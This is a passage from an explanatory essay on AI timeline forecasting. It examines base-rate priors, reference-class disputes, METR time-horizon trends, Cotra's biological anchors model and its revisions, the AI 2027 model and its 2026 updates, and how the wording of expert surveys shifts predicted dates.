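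The conjectures also don't quite fit Davidson's model. With a steady half-life, a conjecture that has been open for 70 years is as likely to be resolved in the next decade as a new one, at about 6%. The table gives 4.0% because Davidson's forecaster becomes more pessimistic with each failure. So even after choosing a class, she has to decide how much weight to give the failures.

Davidson thinks the first class is the most relevant and the conjectures are the least. He combines the classes by judgment and settles on about 1/300, with a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all the arguments for these numbers "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more.

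A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, went further and called the model useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson's defense is that nobody has to take the trials literally. With N = 300, the model amounts to a long-tailed distribution with a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of starting, and people can judge whether that seems reasonable without imagining yearly trials. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. His estimated chance of AGI in the 16 years from the end of 2020 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%, a smaller change than moving from N = 300 to N = 100 would produce.

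### Counting effort instead of years

Ten thousand AI researchers probably make more progress toward AGI in a year than fifty do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He assumes this total grows by 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers, while research effort in the United States as a whole has grown by about 4.3% a year. Growth of 11% produces about 2.5 times as many 1% increases, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

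With N still at 300 ordinary years, the 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 failures and the next ten as about 25 trials. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 25/498, or 5%, about twice what it was with calendar years. The additional past failures lower the chance, but when N is large, the additional future trials raise it by more.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To choose a first-trial chance, he needs to know how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. He uses OpenAI's estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over that period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

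As of the end of 2020, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computation. The computation estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to a recent start date. He then gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and got 8% overall. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

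The calculations based on computation require a forecast of how much companies will spend. Davidson considered budgets from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest training run in 2036, and noted that the higher figure is plausible only if earlier systems look promising. Forecasting spending makes the method more realistic, but the person in isolation would then need to know a good deal about how AI is progressing.

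### Rival classes

AGI belongs to many classes at once, and its estimated probability depends on which one a forecaster uses. This is the reference class problem, and it also affects estimates of a man's chance of living to 80, which depend on how he is described. The problem is worse for AGI because insurers can learn which descriptions matter from thousands of deaths, while AGI forecasters have no comparable data.

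Davidson's reviewers suggested several more classes. AGI could belong with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, most of which nobody has achieved. It could also belong with inventions that people imagined long before they could build them, such as flying machines. Another option is to treat AGI as the end of a long process of automation and ask how fast that process has gone.

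One comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* instead bases its argument on the people asking when AGI will arrive. If the number of people interested in AI's arrival keeps doubling until AGI exists, about half of them will live during the last doubling before it, so a typical interested person should expect AGI soon. But assuming that the doubling will continue until AGI arrives is a strong assumption, because the arrival date is unknown.

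A forecaster can check a reference class by applying it to other technologies. Another comment on the same report pointed out that Davidson's prior should apply equally well to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's fourth class partly addresses this. He supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, will be built within ten years. A forecaster who gave each of the ten a 10% chance per decade would expect one, more than twice Davidson's figure. She would have to lower her probabilities or explain why AGI is more likely than the other nine.

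### Sempere's discontinuities

Some people expect AI to advance by a sudden jump, which could bring AGI much earlier than extrapolating past progress would suggest. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. But the researchers searched specifically for jumps, so their list can't show how common jumps are.

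The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to fix this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities, read about each, and judged that 12 had shown a big one, including aviation and radar. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a "large and robust" discontinuity, which leaves 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%. Among the technologies with big discontinuities, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. Sempere turned this into a chance of about 1% a year.

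For AI he raised the 10% figure to 30% and the 1% figure to 2%, and said he was not doing this "in a principled way". If the yearly chance is constant, his original figures give about a 1% chance of a large jump within ten years, and his adjusted figures give about 5.5%. Most of the final estimate therefore comes from the adjustment. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have been a jump. A commenter replied that GPT-3 had merely continued a trend its makers had predicted.

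*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* praises Sempere's analysis because readers can inspect it. A skeptic can accept the 12 out of 50 and reject the 30%. But even the 12 depend on Sempere's own reading, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him find too many.

### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists call a forecast based on a reference class an outside view, and one based on the details of the case an inside view. *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to design a school curriculum. The team can find out how long other teams took (the outside view) or think through the work ahead (the inside view).

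In 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether this works for AI. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one, and concluded that there "*is* no outside view of when AI will arrive". Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons can be useful. He proposed collecting past predictions of events that the predictors had called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that if the class of comparable cases isn't immediately obvious, people can't make one up and call it an outside view.

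Yudkowsky's standard seems too strict, since it would also rule out many ordinary uses of history. An advantage of Hanson's reference class is that someone could build it without knowing what answer it would give. But he only proposed the study, so the class won't provide a number until someone counts the cases.

Supporters of the outside view value it mainly as a check on forecasts of extraordinary events. People who make such forecasts can nearly always explain why the usual patterns don't apply, as investors did during the dotcom boom. Starting from a base rate requires them to state how far their explanation should move the estimate. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains that people also use the phrase to end arguments that should continue. Discussion of that post includes the charge that people pick a reference class because it supports their view. For example,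 they can cite alchemy to argue that AGI will come late or aviation to argue that it will come early. People who choose different classes disagree about what AGI resembles, although they appear to be reporting history.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo argues that "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but now also covers extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He had heard people call Ajeya Cotra's timelines model both an outside view and an inside view. He objects that people use the good record of reference-class forecasting to justify these other methods, which haven't shown a similar record. He thinks forecasters should keep using all the methods but stop calling them outside views.

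One reviewer of the post replied that the distinction had often helped him, and that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term. Another reader still used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. This distinction is sensible, but it gives no reason to trust reasoning from patterns more. A forecaster who writes "on the outside view, 5% by 2036" should at least name the reference class.

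### When a base rate is a reason

A base rate gives an independent reason for a forecast when the forecaster could have chosen the reference class before knowing what rate it would give, somebody has counted the cases, and people who disagree about AGI would accept the comparison. Bergal's conjectures meet the first two conditions but are a doubtful match for AGI. If a forecaster picks N = 50 because 1/300 seems too pessimistic, her result only restates her judgment, although the formula still keeps her forecasts for different dates consistent with each other.

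Davidson's classes at least rule out a first-year chance of 1/2, and with it the 40% that comes from counting from 2012. They are mainly useful for showing how much other evidence a forecast needs. To move from the 2.6% that N = 300 gives to 40% for AGI by the end of 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about today's systems that is about 25 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from Laplace's 12%, the evidence would need to be only about five times as likely.

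That calculation works only if she hasn't already used the same evidence to choose her starting point. If she counts from 2012 *because* deep learning has been so successful, she has already raised her forecast to account for that success, and shouldn't raise it again when she looks at what the latest systems can do.

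## What can trends and quantitative models justify?

Forecasters often move away from a base rate because of a trend, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI or in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A trend alone can't date AGI, because forecasters must also decide how far it has to go to reach AGI and whether it will continue. Quantitative timeline models turn those decisions into a probability for each year.

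### From assumptions to dates

Most of these models work in roughly the same way. The modeler picks a measurable quantity and a threshold at which she expects AGI, or some step toward it. She assigns a probability distribution to every number she is unsure about. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates when the quantity would reach the threshold, and repeats this thousands of times. If 4,000 of 10,000 runs give a date before the end of 2035, the model's probability of AGI by then is 40%. The simulation shows what the modeler's assumptions imply together, but adds no new information about AI.

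The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

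In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a forecaster starts from 16 hours, the horizon must double about 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and about 7 times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours). The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months.

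| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A month of work | 3.4 | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| A year of work | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

The dates are counted from May 2026. If the forecaster thinks the two thresholds are equally likely to be right, and the two doubling times are too, each of the four dates has a 25% probability. Her cumulative probability reaches 50% in May 2028 and 100% in June 2030. A full model does the same calculation with more inputs and finer distributions.

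The human working times, the AI systems' success rates and the past doublings are measurements. The forecaster has to judge whether the doublings will continue, and whether to extrapolate from all the years since 2019 or only the recent ones. She also has to judge whether an AI system that completes half of all year-long software tasks would be AGI, or at least close to it. She can't determine this from METR's data, and choosing year-long tasks instead of month-long ones makes the forecast date 14 to 25 months later.

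### How much the measurements can bear

Even the measured starting point is uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, more than the number needed to get from 16 hours to a month. The interval was so wide because there were too few hard tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

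The human times are noisy too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much such errors matter. The modeler changes one input at a time, keeps the others fixed, and sees how far the forecast date moves.

| Change | Extra doublings | Delay at four months each | Delay at seven months each |
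| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True horizons 30% below the measured ones | 0.5 | 2 months | 4 months |
| True horizons 60% below the measured ones | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Threshold of a year instead of a month | 3.6 | 14 months | 25 months |
| Horizons 100 times shorter | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

In an exponential extrapolation, a 30% error in the starting point shifts the forecast by only half a doubling. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it affects every later doubling.

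The last row of the table is plausible. According to a note on limitations by METR (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, partly because AI systems perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates in other domains, but from very different levels. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive work, a forecast based on software gives a date only for one of AI's stronger domains.

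Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

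Lee's figures suggest that growth was faster on the harder stretch than on the easy one. Horizons went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months across the easy stretch. They then reached 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every three and a half months on the harder stretch. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours rather than 12, the later doublings took less than five months each. Because the later stretch was harder, the horizons, if anything, understate how much progress sped up.

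Extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would then imply very different ceilings. Its measurements therefore support extrapolating the trend by four months much better than by four years.

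Finally, METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. The professionals who set the human times had little context, like a new hire, and a computer can score the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer evidence on how useful AI systems are for AI research. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

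Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the work forecasters want to predict. But it covers only a few months, and Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic.

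### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, before METR's trend existed, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential timeline model of its time. Her model estimates when some project will be able to afford enough computation to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. It measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

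To estimate how much computation transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She then considered several ways to count the computation that "trained" it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises these biological anchors and the weights she gave them:

| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
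| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a system with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same network with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
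| Neural network, long feedback | The same network with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

The feedback times measure how much data, in units of the AI system's experience, it takes to tell whether a change has improved the system. Cotra called them the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

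The second part of the model forecasts what a project can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Combining the two parts of the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

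Past trends in prices and algorithms were measured, but Cotra had to judge how long they would last. The weights were entirely judgments, as were some adjustments to the anchors. For example, counting a brain's computation from birth to age 32 gives about 10²⁷, but Cotra thought this far too low, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and raised it tenfold.

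### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computation has no useful connection to the computation AGI will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about brains and chips to see that the two use energy differently. He thinks they would also see that the two use computation differently if they understood how either produces intelligence.

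Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. He thinks forecasters can graph only the first. Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computing power needed at a regular interval, but Yudkowsky thinks one smooth rate can't capture it. Applied to the past, the rate implies that researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power, which he finds absurd. He also argues that people who want AGI will look for methods that need less computing power than the one in the model.

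Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report never assumed today's methods would be the ones to succeed. He argued that by the time a project can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date. Karnofsky makes the same argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

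Yudkowsky doubted even the limit, because he suspected that systems built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however much computation they used. He also distrusted the report's median of 30 years away, because AI forecasts have a reputation for always predicting AI 30 years after their publication. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, while others who had used the report put theirs at 15 years or less.

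Karnofsky's reply answers the objection that the report ignores new methods, but it weakens the claim that the report gives a probability distribution. An upper limit of 2052 is compatible with a median of 2030 or 2045. Cotra also goes further than an upper limit in the report, writing that the probabilities are best read as "a rough central estimate" after allowing for both delays that the model leaves out and routes that need less compute. She made that allowance by informal judgment, outside the model's calculation.

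### Which inputs failed

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits Cotra's forecast. He thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. AGI hadn't arrived when he wrote, so his judgment relies partly on newer forecasts that may also be wrong. But several of Cotra's inputs were predictions about the 2020s that can be compared with what happened.

Cotra's main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the gain was later estimated at about 200%. She was close on spending and the price of computation. Overall, she expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold each year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The anchors mattered less, since the extreme ones roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes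 the result.

To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that transformative AI needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (the medium anchor) and that training compute grows at a constant rate from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| × 1.3 (Cotra's assumption) | × 3.6 | 21 |
| × 1.7 (the trend in her main source) | × 4.7 | 17 |
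| × 3.0, with her growth in computing power | × 8.3 | 12 |
| × 3.0, with actual growth in computing power | × 10.7 | 11 |

(Cotra's own median was later than the first row because she expected growth to slow down.)

Correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone (second row) removes nine of the 21 years. Her main source was the study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved about every 16 months. She judged that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't aim at it as directly as at an image test, and lengthened the halving time to two or three years. That judgment accounts for about four of the nine years. The other five come from relying on the study itself, which followed an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Gains at the frontier were faster.

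Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the passage and argued more generally that the output of an elaborate model can depend largely on one or two numbers.

A better sensitivity analysis might have revealed the problem. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for important inputs such as the halving time for algorithms. The final curve therefore left out most of her uncertainty about algorithms. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by about 2030. When the analyst John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model in 2025, he got about 2030 as the date for AGI.

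Yudkowsky's record here is mixed. Alexander sees no sign so far of the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought would invalidate the calculation, and systems descended from GPT-3 have kept improving. But Yudkowsky did say that 2050 was too late and that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge. The input for knowledge is the one that failed.

### The AI 2027 model and faster-than-exponential growth

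One method in the *AI 2027* timelines model, published in April 2025, extended METR's trend to the point where AI could replace the best human programmers. It gave substantial weight to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

This small-looking assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many such doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40, months, after which the time horizon would be infinite. Going from 16 hours to a working year would take 21 months, instead of 28 if every doubling took four months.

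In a 2025 critique, titotal argued that the group had given too little reason for this curve, and that it made the forecast oddly insensitive to present abilities. The numbers above illustrate the second point. If today's horizon were one minute instead of 16 hours, ordinary exponential growth would delay a horizon of one working year by 40 months. The superexponential curve would delay it by only 12 months, although the AI would be almost a thousand times less capable by this measure. The forecast therefore depends much more on the choice of curve than on METR's data.

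Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms, and the group revised the model. He still defended faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility. The group's main argument is that an AI system at least as good as people at tasks of *every* length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system arrives, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, which is impossible under exponential growth.

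The argument is sound, but it concerns only the end of the curve. It doesn't show whether doubling times begin to shorten at task lengths of an hour, a month or a decade, and an earlier start would bring the forecast date forward. METR's finding that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola counts against an early start, though only for models up to March 2025. The later fall in doubling time from seven months to four could be the beginning of a steady shortening or a one-off drop.

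Another reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. In 2025 this was mostly conjecture. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week METR investigation, published in November 2026, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports including feedback in a model, but one speedup at one company doesn't establish that each further doubling of the horizon will take 10% less time.

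People who run the same model can also choose different inputs. FutureSearch (2025), the forecasting company that helped write the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project later replaced the 2025 model with a new one, whose first milestone is the *automated coder*. This milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks forward by about a year and a half.

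Several kinds of revision contributed to these shifts. The group added new data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. It also switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, which changed the measurements of existing models. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, reaching different numbers from the same data.

Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, a judgment based on his impression of Opus 4.6. The effect is easy to estimate if growth is plainly exponential. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour.

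- Reaching three working years at 5.5 months per doubling takes 69 months.
- Reaching three working years at 4 months per doubling takes 50 months.
- Reaching one working year at 4 months per doubling takes 44 months.

The faster doubling time accounts for 19 months of the 25-month reduction, and the lower requirement accounts for the other 6. The group's actual model gives different figures because it includes feedback from AI research. But Lifland's median moved by a similar amount even though the update lists no cut in his requirement, so most of the April revision seems to have come from the trend.

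Kokotajlo may also have counted Opus 4.6 twice. The model's long measured horizon had already helped to shorten his estimate of the doubling time. He used the same evidence again if he then lowered the threshold because of the model's success at long tasks, but not if he did so because he saw abilities in daily use that METR's tasks don't capture. The update's one-line explanation doesn't make clear which reason he had.

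In an August 16 update, AI Futures Project added two sources of evidence from outside METR's tasks, AI companies' revenue and uplift, which is the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' productivity. It uses both to estimate how much effective computation an automated coder will need. In the model, the part of uplift above 1 grows roughly exponentially while that milestone is still far off. For example, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as productive, the 0.5 doubles at a fairly steady rate. The doublings get shorter as AI takes over more coding tasks.

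The new evidence helps because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best systems, but interpreting it also takes judgment. Companies can count revenue precisely, but modelers have to guess how much revenue corresponds to an automated coder. Uplift is hard to measure even today. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while progress on the company's benchmark scores had only about doubled in speed. Both figures could be right, since research also involves waiting for experiments and decisions, but using one instead of the other in a model would produce a very different date.

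A model's published forecast can also change when nobody has learned anything new. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* after some news articles misread the group's revisions. The model's website used to open with Lifland's inputs and now opens with Kokotajlo's. When it was made, that switch alone moved the median that visitors saw first by about two years.

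### What the precision hides

Readers can use a model to find the source of a disagreement, as well as to try their own numbers. A reader of the April update asked what explained the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland. One way to find out is to replace one man's inputs to the model with the other's, one at a time. Models also make mistakes easier to find. Alexander could trace Cotra's error to her estimate for algorithms because she had written down a number in 2020. If she had written only that AGI would probably come around mid-century, he could have said that this now looked late, but he couldn't have explained why.

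The final percentages can still seem more accurate than they are. If a model implies a 40% probability, a computer can estimate that figure to within about one percentage point using 10,000 random draws. But that margin covers only sampling error. Wrong assumptions may put the probability off by far more, and running more draws won't correct them.

The forecast also depends on how the inputs are linked. In the first example, the forecaster gave even odds to a threshold of a month or a year, and to a doubling time of four or seven months, and treated the two as independent. Suppose she decides instead that fast growth on METR's tasks suggests they are unrealistically easy, so she pairs four-month doublings with the year-long threshold and seven-month doublings with the month-long one. Every draw then falls in May or September 2028. If she reverses the pairing, half of the draws fall in July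 2027 and half in June 2030. The odds on each input are the same in both cases, but the two possible dates are four months apart in the first and almost three years apart in the second.

Her forecast may leave out the most important input, the probability that its assumptions are false. Her original curve reached 100% in June 2030 because she assumed in every draw that the trend would continue and that one of the two thresholds was right. If she gives a 40% chance that one of these assumptions is false, and that AGI will then come after June 2030 or never, her curve reaches only 30% in May 2028 instead of 50%, and her median becomes two years later, June 2030. She can't determine from METR's data whether the 40% should be 10% or 60%.

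Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders stress-test influential timeline models, including their core assumptions, as thoroughly as they would climate or economic models. They could start with the chance that the whole approach is wrong. Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that all her anchors were far too low. Her forecast went wrong because algorithms improved much faster than she expected, a possibility for which she had made no comparable allowance.

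## How does the way of asking change the answer?

Instead of building a model, forecasters can also ask AI researchers for dates. Researchers can allow for surprises in their answers without stating them as assumptions, as a modeler would have to. But the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey, one group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years. A second group, drawn at random from the same respondents, was asked an equivalent question and gave a 50% chance of this happening within 34 years.

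### Three answers in two formats

Those figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main forecasting target is *high-level machine intelligence*, which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". In the recent surveys, respondents are told to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it.

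Each respondent gives three points on a cumulative curve. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, she says how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* format, she gives the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023, which had these medians:

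| Question | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The first group put the probability at 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20. The second put it at 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, twice as long in both cases. Hundreds of people answered in each format, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves fitted to all the answers.

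In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) already found this effect in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers. They called the two formats logically equivalent, but respondents treated them differently on every prediction question. Their regression implies that the fixed-probabilities format shortened timelines by about 29%. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 about a slightly easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format gave timelines 57% shorter in that survey.

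Nobody knows which question format is more accurate, so the AI Impacts team gives them equal weight. The best-known result of the 2023 survey, a 50% chance by 2047, is therefore a compromise between about 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other.

That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that made the 2023 survey famous. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the 50% date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The shift still seems real, because it was statistically significant within the fixed-probabilities format alone. Even the format that gave later dates in 2023 produced an estimate of 34 years, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Repeating the same questions can show that opinion has moved, even if it can't establish the right date.

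Comparing surveys that used different formats is harder. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 only for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answer for 50% was 2040, while researchers surveyed in 2016 gave about 2061. The gap may be due at least partly to the questions rather than to a loss of confidence, because half of the 2016 researchers answered in the format that produces later dates. Their target was also more demanding, since the earlier survey required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human.

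### The curve nobody drew

Three answers don't make a distribution, so the analysts fit a curve through them. Most of these surveys use the cumulative gamma curve

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx,

where the integral runs from 0 to t years, k controls the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) makes it end at 1. A computer picks the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities.

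Suppose someone gave the median answers of a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 comes within two percentage points of all three. It also implies two figures she never gave, a 24% chance within ten years and 99% within a hundred. The 24% is hard to object to because it lies between two of her answers, but the 99% is an extrapolation.

Extrapolation matters much more when the answers are low. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation. In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these answers reaches 50% after about 150 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, fits them about equally well but reaches 50% after about 215 years. The 65-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve,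 because the answers stop at 10%.

Any gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it represents a respondent who thinks machines may never reach the target as certain that they will. People do hold such views about other AI milestones. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers' average estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2200 was only 83%. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick a box marked "never", but the 2023 survey had them type in a number of years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, so a few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they had no other way to say "never".

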